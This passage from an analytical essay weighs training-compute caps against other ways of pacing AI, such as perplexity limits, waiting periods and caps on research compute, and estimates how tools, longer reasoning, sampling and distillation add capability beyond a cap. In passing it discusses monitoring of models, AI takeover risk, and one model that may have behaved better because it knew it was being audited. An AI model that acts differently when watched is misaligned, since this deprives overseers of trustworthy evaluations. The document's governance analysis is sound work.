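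The project prefers larger runs to better methods because methods leak. A researcher can carry an idea out of the building in their head, but inspectors can count chips. One of the plan's authors puts numbers on this in *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*: 67 per cent of progress in methods and data would reach secret projects, but only 10 per cent of model weights (a model's trained parameters) would. If half of all progress comes from methods and half from training compute, the share that a secret project could use is

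0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.38

The figure for methods is so high because Plan A would make nearly all AI research public, so that outsiders could check whether it was safe. The project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* divides the world's large clusters into two kinds. Research data centres handle training and experiments under American and Chinese auditors. Anyone can see almost everything that happens there except the model weights and some of the data. Inference data centres run only approved models and can keep most customers' business private. An AI that does AI research has to run in a research data centre, so monitoring under Plan A covers the use of finished models for AI research as well as their training.

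The project expects this to be safe mainly because it thinks secret projects would be small and slow. Alexander reports its estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In a reply under Mowshowitz's post, a project member estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, and roughly a 10 per cent chance of building, undetected and before 2040, an AI that outperforms top human experts. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* puts the risk at about 20 per cent, but also counts cases where a secret project is only on course to overtake the legal ones and forces them to act. Both sources put the chance that the deal itself breaks down or badly degrades higher, at about 50 per cent over ten years.

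The same author gives a ten-year slowdown that relied on harsh compute caps, with no exceptions for safety research, a 50 per cent chance of leading to a great future, against 95 per cent for a well-run Plan A and 20 per cent for no slowdown. The author objects to plain caps because safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to do much of the work. The percentages are one person's guesses about a plan that person helped to write, so the 95 per cent deserves little weight. But even on these numbers, a plain cap is far better than no slowdown.

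Forethought objects that Plan A's extra chips become dangerous if the deal collapses. The project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore go about 25 times as fast as without the deal if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. Plan A addresses this risk by putting each country's data centres where its rival can destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would order such an attack, because it would lose its own data centres too. Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software advance slowly, since adding chips later is easier than scrapping them.

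A training cap has the same weakness if it limits only the size of each run. Companies could keep buying chips to serve customers, and on the day the cap failed they could use all those chips for one run.

### Cheap training and unmonitored clusters

backslashN argued that Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure had undermined some agreements, and gave Plan A as an example. On this reading, the plan could make methods public because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models take so little compute to train, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be large enough to be dangerous, or may be already. Another commenter concluded that secret projects are easier than in the project's models, so the pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that a model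 as strong as Fable 5.0 still needs about 10^26 FLOP, and that one as strong as Fable 5.2 needs more.

Nesov's point holds for small actors, at least for now, but not for governments. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need nearly ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a cluster that size is hard to overlook. In the discussion under *Additional Research for Plan A*, the project estimates that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a median equal to 1.5 million H100s before allowing for the chance of detection. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips would finish 10^26 FLOP in two days. Since Plan A can't count on secret projects being unable to train a model of 2026's size, it depends on their having too little compute for their own research, and on the public research effort finding few new methods for them to copy.

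The disclosure weakens the second of these supports. Kaplan attributes most of the recent capability growth to better methods. If methods supplied, say, 80 per cent of progress, the leakage calculated above would be 56 per cent instead of 38. Plan A's regulators would try to hold that share down, and the disclosure suggests they would have to suppress the main source of recent progress to do it.

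### What the record of deployed models supports

People often argue from experience that because today's models have caused no catastrophe, the amount of compute used to train them is safe. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement makes a more careful claim, that models already in wide use probably won't contribute to a loss of human control however people combine or configure them. Because this claim is about particular trained models, the commenter wants to ban all new ones, whereas a compute cap would allow new models that take no more compute to train.

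A training run that uses no more compute than Grok 4 could still produce a model unlike any that people have experience with. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, a run of the same size in December 2026 is equivalent to one of 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP with the older methods. If they have improved twentyfold a year, it is equivalent to one of about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

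The absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, even for the models people have used. If each of a dozen leading models had carried an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of seeing none would still have been 89 per cent. The record also covers only the tools and prompts people have tried so far.

The record does provide fairly good support for a list of approved models, like the one for Plan A's inference data centres. A compute cap could have the same effect as such a list only if it fell as fast as methods improved, so regulators would have to know that rate. If they lowered the cap threefold a year while methods improved tenfold, the strongest permitted model would still gain the equivalent of about a threefold increase in training compute each year.

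## The case for limiting something other than the compute of one run

Regulators would have to keep lowering a compute cap at a rate nobody can measure well, which makes it awkward to write into law. Several people who accept limits on AI would therefore limit something else. Most of their proposals date from November 2026, when "pacing", or deliberately choosing how fast AI develops, had become popular in Washington and San Francisco. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what the word meant or how to carry it out.

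The proposals affect different parts of the safety margin. A compute cap sets only C, the FLOP allowed in one run. A limit on pretraining loss would also cancel the benefit of better pretraining methods, since a developer who used them would reach the limit with less compute. Limits on research are meant to lower a, the yearly rate at which methods improve.

### Common limits on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known proposal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of text. The natural thing to track is then how well the model predicts. The usual measure is log-perplexity, which is the pretraining loss under another name. For each token in a test text, take the probability p that the model gave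 to the token that actually came next, and average over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

OpenAI published this figure for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. OpenAI's public model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as models reach about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which capabilities. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them.

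Pachocki also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A second limit would follow, with its own milestone. Pachocki doesn't give a number for the first limit, but if it were in his window it would apply soon. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year. If that continued, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four, which means early 2027.

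A loss limit has a clear advantage over a FLOP cap if efficiency is improving quickly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus responded to the proposal by arguing that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute better, so perplexity is a much better guide than compute alone. Kaplan agrees that loss reflects a model's ability far better than its training FLOP does. But a loss limit doesn't remove the uncertainty about where danger begins. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity, and Pachocki's window is an extrapolation from recent progress.

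### Objections to a loss limit

Loss figures from different companies cannot be compared directly, because each company uses its own text and its own units. The losses of Anthropic's models range from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026. These are far below anything OpenAI has reported, but that does not make Anthropic's models better. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kaplan says only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

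One cause is the way a model divides text into tokens. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.70 per token, and another splits it into 350 tokens with an average loss of 0.50, both have a total loss of 175. They predict the passage equally well, but the second appears to be far below Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that a naive limit would be unfair to Anthropic for this reason. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenization was not hard.

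In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov corrected for tokenisation across 19 openly released models, using text that appeared after all of them were trained. The main result was much the same whether the text was code, web pages or a mixture. A regulator could do the same with secret text, provided companies gave it access to their raw models.

Deliberate distortion is harder to deal with. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be arbitrarily capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Much smaller distortions would be enough. If a developer cut the probability of every correct token by 2 per cent and spread the difference over nonsense, log-perplexity would rise by 0.02, which is the full width of Pachocki's window and equal to nearly seven weeks of progress at the 2026 rate.

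An inspector would probably notice anything so crude. Kaplan worries about ordinary-looking choices, which 机器之心 lists: changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. All of these can worsen the loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. They also cost almost nothing, since no customer pays for low pretraining loss. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, but concedes that intentional sabotage would be easy. Perplexity is therefore a decent measure only for companies that want to cooperate.

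The limit also misses whatever happens after pretraining. It would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, a more capable model with a higher loss. Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would escape in this way. The outcome was each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and Ivanov fitted it to the model's log-perplexity and release date:

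score = constant + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c measures yearly improvement among models with equal perplexity. It was 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall, a ratio of 52 per cent (interval 35 to 75). On that evidence, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models. The sampled models also come from a period when developers could improve both stages. Under a cap, developers would put more effort into the second stage, so progress could well continue at more than half its uncapped speed.

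Kaplan thinks this shift would be dangerous as well as unhelpful. Developers would apply very intense reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, or even slip next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan also compares four models that were post-trained together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better, fall as the pretrained model gets stronger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

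This evidence only weakly supports the conclusion. Kaplan calls it preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better for the auditors. The comparison also varies the pretrained model while keeping post-training roughly the same, whereas the claim is about adding more reinforcement learning. OpenAI worries that lower loss could instead make models harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but answers that the monitoring models improve too.

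Zach Stein-Perlman raises a different objection in a comment under Davidmanheim's post, which is that a company waiting at a loss limit keeps accumulating better methods. If they improved tenfold during a year's wait, the company could train the equivalent of a run ten times as large on the same chips as soon as the limit rose. Anyone who had stolen the methods wouldn't have to wait. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic raises the same problem. It applies equally to a FLOP cap.

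### Kaplan's combined measures

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning. He would also track a capabilities index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much people remain involved. His company calculates the index for finished models, so it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. A developer has less reason to deliberately lower its score on the index, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors could catch the lie.

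Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, would do part of the checking. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having them. They matter because the strongest models are often internal, and a company is most likely to use its internal models to speed up its own research. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

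The measures are less definite than a count of operations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three indicators of AI-accelerated research: the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. But when METR, with unusually good access, assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It would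 be hard to base a legal limit on a quantity that both insiders and well-placed outsiders find so uncertain.

A capabilities index also comes too late to prevent the training of a dangerous model, which is why MIRI prefers FLOP. Kaplan partly answers this by arguing that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, before the riskier stage begins. A score measured after training can still be used to govern what a company does with the model, and his measures fit with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in this respect.

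### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a general duty to pace the frontier, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

Under the speed limit, a company that finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Separately, the government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

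Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, generously assumes that such a 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

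In the same model, postponing Anthropic's next pretraining run by six weeks has a much smaller effect. It delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company's other research continues during the pause and presumably improves the run when it starts. These estimates come from one group's model and are very uncertain, but they matter for compute caps because holding back one large run may achieve little if nothing restrains the research around it.

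A waiting period also has gaps, because people and older models can continue capabilities research throughout it. If the new model is on sale, customers might use it for that research too. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish rules that restrict only a company's internal use from "uniform" rules that also cover outside use. They also describe a freeze, under which nobody may use a model above a chosen capability level for AI research, however old the model is. A freeze is closer to a cap than a waiting period is, because a waiting period delays each model's contribution but lets the models that do research keep getting stronger indefinitely.

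### A cap on research compute

The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much of a company's computing goes into improving AI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, with its owner, chip type, running time and data. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. The company would publish the totals and an independent auditor would check them. On a website of the same name, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities.

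In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research. Another 2 per cent serves customers but also counts toward the cap, because the company trains on the results. Under a 20 per cent cap, the share for serving customers would grow to 51 per cent, and the share for safety and other permitted research would nearly triple to 11 per cent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by one year. They think that is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

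Much depends on what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, 2026) would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because restricting a harmless project does less harm than exempting one that speeds up AI. A company could still relabel its work or rent chips elsewhere. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company reporting 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent.

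The cap is also a percentage, so the amount of research it permits grows with the company. Going from 66 per cent to 15 cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4, but a company that doubled its chips every year would regain the original amount in just over two years. The cap also doesn't limit the compute used to train any single model. Fifteen per cent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI, running for nine months at 40 per cent of peak speed, would perform about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly five times what Grok 4 used.

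elifland and romeo judge a cap on research compute about as good as a waiting period or freeze, or slightly better. They would ideally combine them, because the cap slows research at once while the delay or freeze has better long-term effects.

### Bans on traits, and the White House accord

Some legislators want to ban AI systems based on what they can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The article's headline says the bill would criminalise today's AI. Congress has not passed the bill.

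A ban on traits directly targets what people fear, and better training methods do not weaken it. But an official can usually confirm a trait only by testing a system that already exists, so this part of the bill has the same timing problem as a capabilities index. The wording also matters, because the ban starts below the frontier if the list describes abilities that present models have, and may take effect too late if it describes only superintelligence.

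The White House Accord on Super Intelligence seems to be a looser commitment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes it as an agreement among AI companies to set safety standards and best practices, and Amodei says it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. By these descriptions, it gives companies a forum where they might agree on a limit. Altman would like them to discuss perplexity there.

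### What a FLOP cap still does better

| Quantity limited | When the developer knows it | What an outsider must see to check it | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP in one run | Before the run | Chips, power use and running time | Better methods, tools and longer reasoning |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast before the run, exactly after pretraining | The raw model's predictions on secret text | Reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning |
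| Capabilities index | After training | The finished model at full strength | Abilities that the tests omit, and theft of the model |
| Age of models doing AI research | After training | Every internal use of new models | Research by people and older models |
| Share of compute for capabilities research | Continuously | Logs of all the company's work | Very large single runs and growth in total compute |

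A FLOP cap gives the earliest warning that an outsider can check. A developer can forecast a model's loss before a run, but the forecast relies on the developer's own unpublished experiments, so an inspector would have to trust it or see the experiments. If a FLOP cap covers all of training, as MIRI's does, extra reinforcement learning counts towards the total, so a developer can't get around the cap by moving work there from pretraining.

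Rival governments could also check a FLOP cap without revealing much to each other. Pachocki hesitated to publish even a few loss figures because they show competitors where OpenAI stands, and Anthropic's redactions suggest the same reluctance. The United States and China would presumably guard such information at least as closely. They would also worry about secret projects, which would not report their loss or how they divide their compute, but would still need chips and electricity.

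Most of the alternatives require much of the same verification. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research, including a delay in internal use, requires verified accounts of compute, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

Lowering a FLOP cap adds to the safety margin, while limiting research makes the existing margin last longer. Suppose methods improve tenfold a year and the cap leaves a thousandfold margin, which would last three years. Lowering the cap by a factor of ten would add one year. Slowing research until methods improve only 3.2-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, would add three years. If the cap starts with no margin, slowing research adds no time, but lowering the cap by a factor of ten still adds a year.

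## How much capability can be added without a larger training run

A developer whose model has reached the cap can still make it more capable. In the margin formula, e is the compute-equivalent gain from these improvements. A cap on total training compute covers improvements that need further training, but not those that only use more computation when the model runs.

### Equal loss, unequal models

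Kaplan's December 2026 article compares models whose pretraining loss is almost the same but whose abilities differ. He measures ability on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from exam design, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model together, so two models need not have taken the same tests. 机器之心 gives the figures:

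| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Losses can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o, and it scored 22 points higher on the index with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI finds that the best models without trained reasoning improved by about 6 points a year on its own version of the index. At that rate, a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years.

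Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough way to convert score gains into training compute. GPT-4.5 had more pretraining and scored 10 points higher. If it took ten times the compute, which OpenAI has not confirmed, then 10 points correspond to a factor of ten, and o3's 22-point gain corresponds to a factor of about 160. But GPT-4.5 also benefited from nine more months of improvements in methods. If methods improve fourfold a year, the rate that *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* assumes in its analysis of GPT-4.5, the 10 points took nearly thirty times the effective compute, and o3's gain corresponds to a factor of about 1,500. Both figures for o3 are large, but they differ by a factor of ten because of one assumption about methods, so neither is much use as an estimate.

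The comparison shows that pretraining loss does not set an upper limit on what a model can do. It does not show that the extra ability took little compute, because neither company has said how much its post-training used. If OpenAI used as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as on pretraining, a cap on total training compute would have counted all of it. The comparison also does not separate the effect of training o1 and o3 to reason at length from the effect of the extra inference compute they used in the tests. And equal loss on one set of text does not prove that the pretrained models were equally good. OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement.

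The jump may have been partly a one-off. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing that nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining has since started to improve again. Anthropic's 2026 models show smaller gaps in score at nearly equal loss. An internal model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4. Epoch AI finds that scores have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the 3.6-point difference equals about three months of progress. The internal model may simply have had less post-training.

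### More reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1 is the best public case because DeepSeek disclosed how much compute its training used. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone raised the V3 base model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71 per cent. It later put all of R1's additional training at about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used for V3 itself. If the chips had worked as efficiently as in pretraining, that would be about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. They were probably less efficient, which would make the true figure lower, so MIRI's separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training might only just have stopped R1.

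Whether a cap counts reinforcement learning depends on its wording. The European Union's AI Act refers to the "cumulative compute used for training". Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that this phrase covers the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators interpret it quite broadly. A treaty would do better to name reinforcement learning and to count discarded attempts, which can use most of the compute.

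Reinforcement learning runs into the cap quite soon if the cap counts it. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates the gains from reinforcement learning using charts that OpenAI published for o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute improved the model's mathematics about as much as a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord combined this with earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute has about the same effect as a hundredfold increase in training compute. At those rates, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by ten has the same effect as multiplying training compute by only about 2.2.

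A developer that spends 5 per cent of a capped 10^26 FLOP run on reinforcement learning could raise that share tenfold, to half the run, but would have to cut pretraining from 9.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At Ord's rates, the extra reinforcement learning gains a factor of 2.2 and the cut to pretraining loses a factor of 1.9, so the change achieves almost nothing. Those rates come from 2024 charts, and better training tasks have surely improved them. Some critics also think Ord generalised too far from comparisons between particular reasoning models and their predecessors. Still, the large gains for little extra compute came when reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training, and developers cannot repeat that step.

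### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's worked solutions instead of finding solutions by trial and error, so training it takes much less compute. DeepSeek compared the two approaches on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model scored 47 per cent on AIME 2024 when reinforcement learning was applied to it directly, and 72.6 per cent when it was trained on R1's solutions.

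A plain cap counts the compute used to train the student but not the teacher, unless it adopts something like Aguirre's rule of adding the teacher's whole total. This omission matters less if the teacher was trained within the cap, because a student seldom surpasses its teacher at what the teacher taught it. Distillation then makes existing ability cheaper and more widespread without raising the maximum. It matters more if the teacher predates the cap and used more compute than the cap allows. Developers could then pass some of the teacher's ability on to new permitted models for as long as the teacher stayed in use.

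Distillation can also raise the maximum. A developer can let a model think for a very long time, keep only the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them quickly. The new model starts where the old one finished, and the developer can repeat the process. Inference compute, which the cap does not count, then serves almost the same purpose as training compute. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of 500 billion active parameters takes about 10^24 FLOP, only 1 per cent of a 10^26 cap. If the developer keeps one token in a thousand, producing a trillion useful ones takes 10^27 FLOP, ten times the cap. A cap that excludes synthetic data generation could therefore leave out the largest part of the compute used to develop a model.

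Distillation also makes progress harder to measure. Models such as Qwen and R1 seem to get far more from each operation than older models did. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a post in a debate about the sources of that progress, accepts that some of this gain comes from distillation, which relies on computation the teacher's developer had already used.

### Tools and scaffolds

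The idea of a compute-equivalent gain comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted a common unit for improvements that researchers had measured on dozens of different benchmarks. Their procedure is to take a model trained with compute C, add the improvement, and measure its performance. They then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to perform as well:

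compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Timo Schick and colleagues, for example, taught Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the tools were therefore equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer could also use a translation system, but this did not significantly improve its results on translation tests, so there it was equivalent to no extra training compute.

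Davidson and colleagues did this for fourteen techniques. Most gave a gain above 5, at less than 1 per cent of the original training cost:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | more than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Writing out reasoning step by step | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| An agent that searches over its own attempts | more than 10 on a coding test | none | 80 times |
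| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | more than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Learning from a teacher model | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |

These figures are out of date. They describe models from 2020 to 2023, and developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the models they sell. Step-by-step prompting therefore adds little to a 2026 model. Even in 2023, it helped less on the newer models that Davidson and colleagues checked. They ran no experiments of their own and relied mostly on papers that introduced the techniques, so their evidence probably under-represents failures. However, many of their figures are lower bounds.

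The gain from some scaffolds can't be expressed as an equivalent increase in training compute. In 2023 one group connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and got it to plan and carry out the synthesis of several substances. A model without tools could not do that, however long it was trained. Such tools can create a danger that a safety margin measured in factors of ten does not account for.

Improving a model after its main training run adds almost nothing to the compute that a cap counts. The fine-tuning for Toolformer took about 10^19 FLOP, and a scaffold written in ordinary code needs no training compute. Caputo points out that the European law regulates "models", while more of the risk may come from the systems and agents built around them.

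General-purpose scaffolds may have less capability left to add. In early 2026, METR used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to compare two commercial programming scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with its own much simpler ones. Neither product clearly did better. A scaffold is limited by the model's ability to use it, and a model that can already plan and keep notes needs less help from software that does these things for it. This argument doesn't apply to scaffolds built for a narrow task with special equipment or data.

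### Longer reasoning

The cheapest way to get more from a finished model is usually to let it think longer. The model writes intermediate steps, checks them and tries another approach when one fails. Ord's estimate that a thousandfold increase in inference is worth a hundredfold increase in training gives a simple rule. If a user multiplies inference compute by k, then

e ≈ k^(2/3)

The older measurements roughly fit the rule. Picking among a hundred answers takes 200 times the inference compute. By the rule, that is worth a 34-fold increase in training compute, and Davidson and colleagues report more than 26. For the agent, which used 80 times the inference compute, the rule gives 19 and the reported figure is more than 10. Step-by-step reasoning did better than the rule, with a gain above 9 from ten times the inference compute, where the rule gives 4.6. In 2021, Andy Jones found a higher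 rate with programs that play the board game Hex. He found that ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the inference compute. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in inference compute would be worth a 350-fold increase in training compute. But in Hex the rules are fully specified and the winner is always clear, which is rarely true of research or business.

Consider a model trained with 10^26 FLOP that has 450 billion active parameters. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes

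2 × (4.5 × 10^11) × 10^4 = 9 × 10^15 FLOP

which is about 22 seconds on one H100 at 40 per cent of peak speed and costs a little over one cent. A thousand times as much thinking takes 9 × 10^18 FLOP, or six and a quarter hours, and costs about $12.50. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the true price may be several times higher. By Ord's rule the long answer would be about as good as a short one from a model trained with 10^28 FLOP, a run that would cost $14 billion in rented chips and that the cap forbids.

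Longer reasoning therefore lets anyone with a few important questions get around the cap for very little money. It can't be used for every question, because 11 million answers of this length take 10^26 FLOP, as much as the training run did. This weakens a cap more if the danger comes from a few very hard tasks, such as finding a flaw in widely used software, than if it comes from millions of AI workers.

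Time is another limit. A single line of reasoning 10 million tokens long takes 28 hours at 100 tokens a second, and it may become incoherent well before the end. Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, the model scored 75.7 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times the compute. The extra compute roughly halved its failures, at a cost few customers would pay.

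### Many samples and teams of agents

A user can also run the same model many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a thousand tries. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave an openly released DeepSeek model 250 attempts at each of a set of real programming problems. The model solved 56 per cent of them at least once, up from 15.9 per cent with a single attempt. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with a single attempt.

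Someone still has to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. Programmers can often run a test, and a computer can check a formal proof. Brown and colleagues found that without such a check, voting and trained judges stopped improving after a few hundred samples. The formula also gives no gain if p is zero, and it overstates the gain when the attempts all make the same mistake.

In a team of agents, a lead agent splits up a task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. In a system Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 led several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The team did 90 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. It also used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times as many for a single agent. In a related test of web research, the number of tokens used explained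 80 per cent of the variation in results, so much of the team's benefit may just come from longer reasoning done in parallel.

Teams of agents can also do worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, using the same tools and token budget. A team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. Teams also helped little once a single agent could already do about 45 per cent of a task. AI research includes both parallel and sequential work, with many experiments that can run side by side and a smaller number of decisions that depend on all of them.

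Training caps don't limit how many samples an owner can draw from a model or how many models can work as a team. Both are limited only by how many chips the owner has, and the owner of a large data centre has plenty.

### Whether the gains add up

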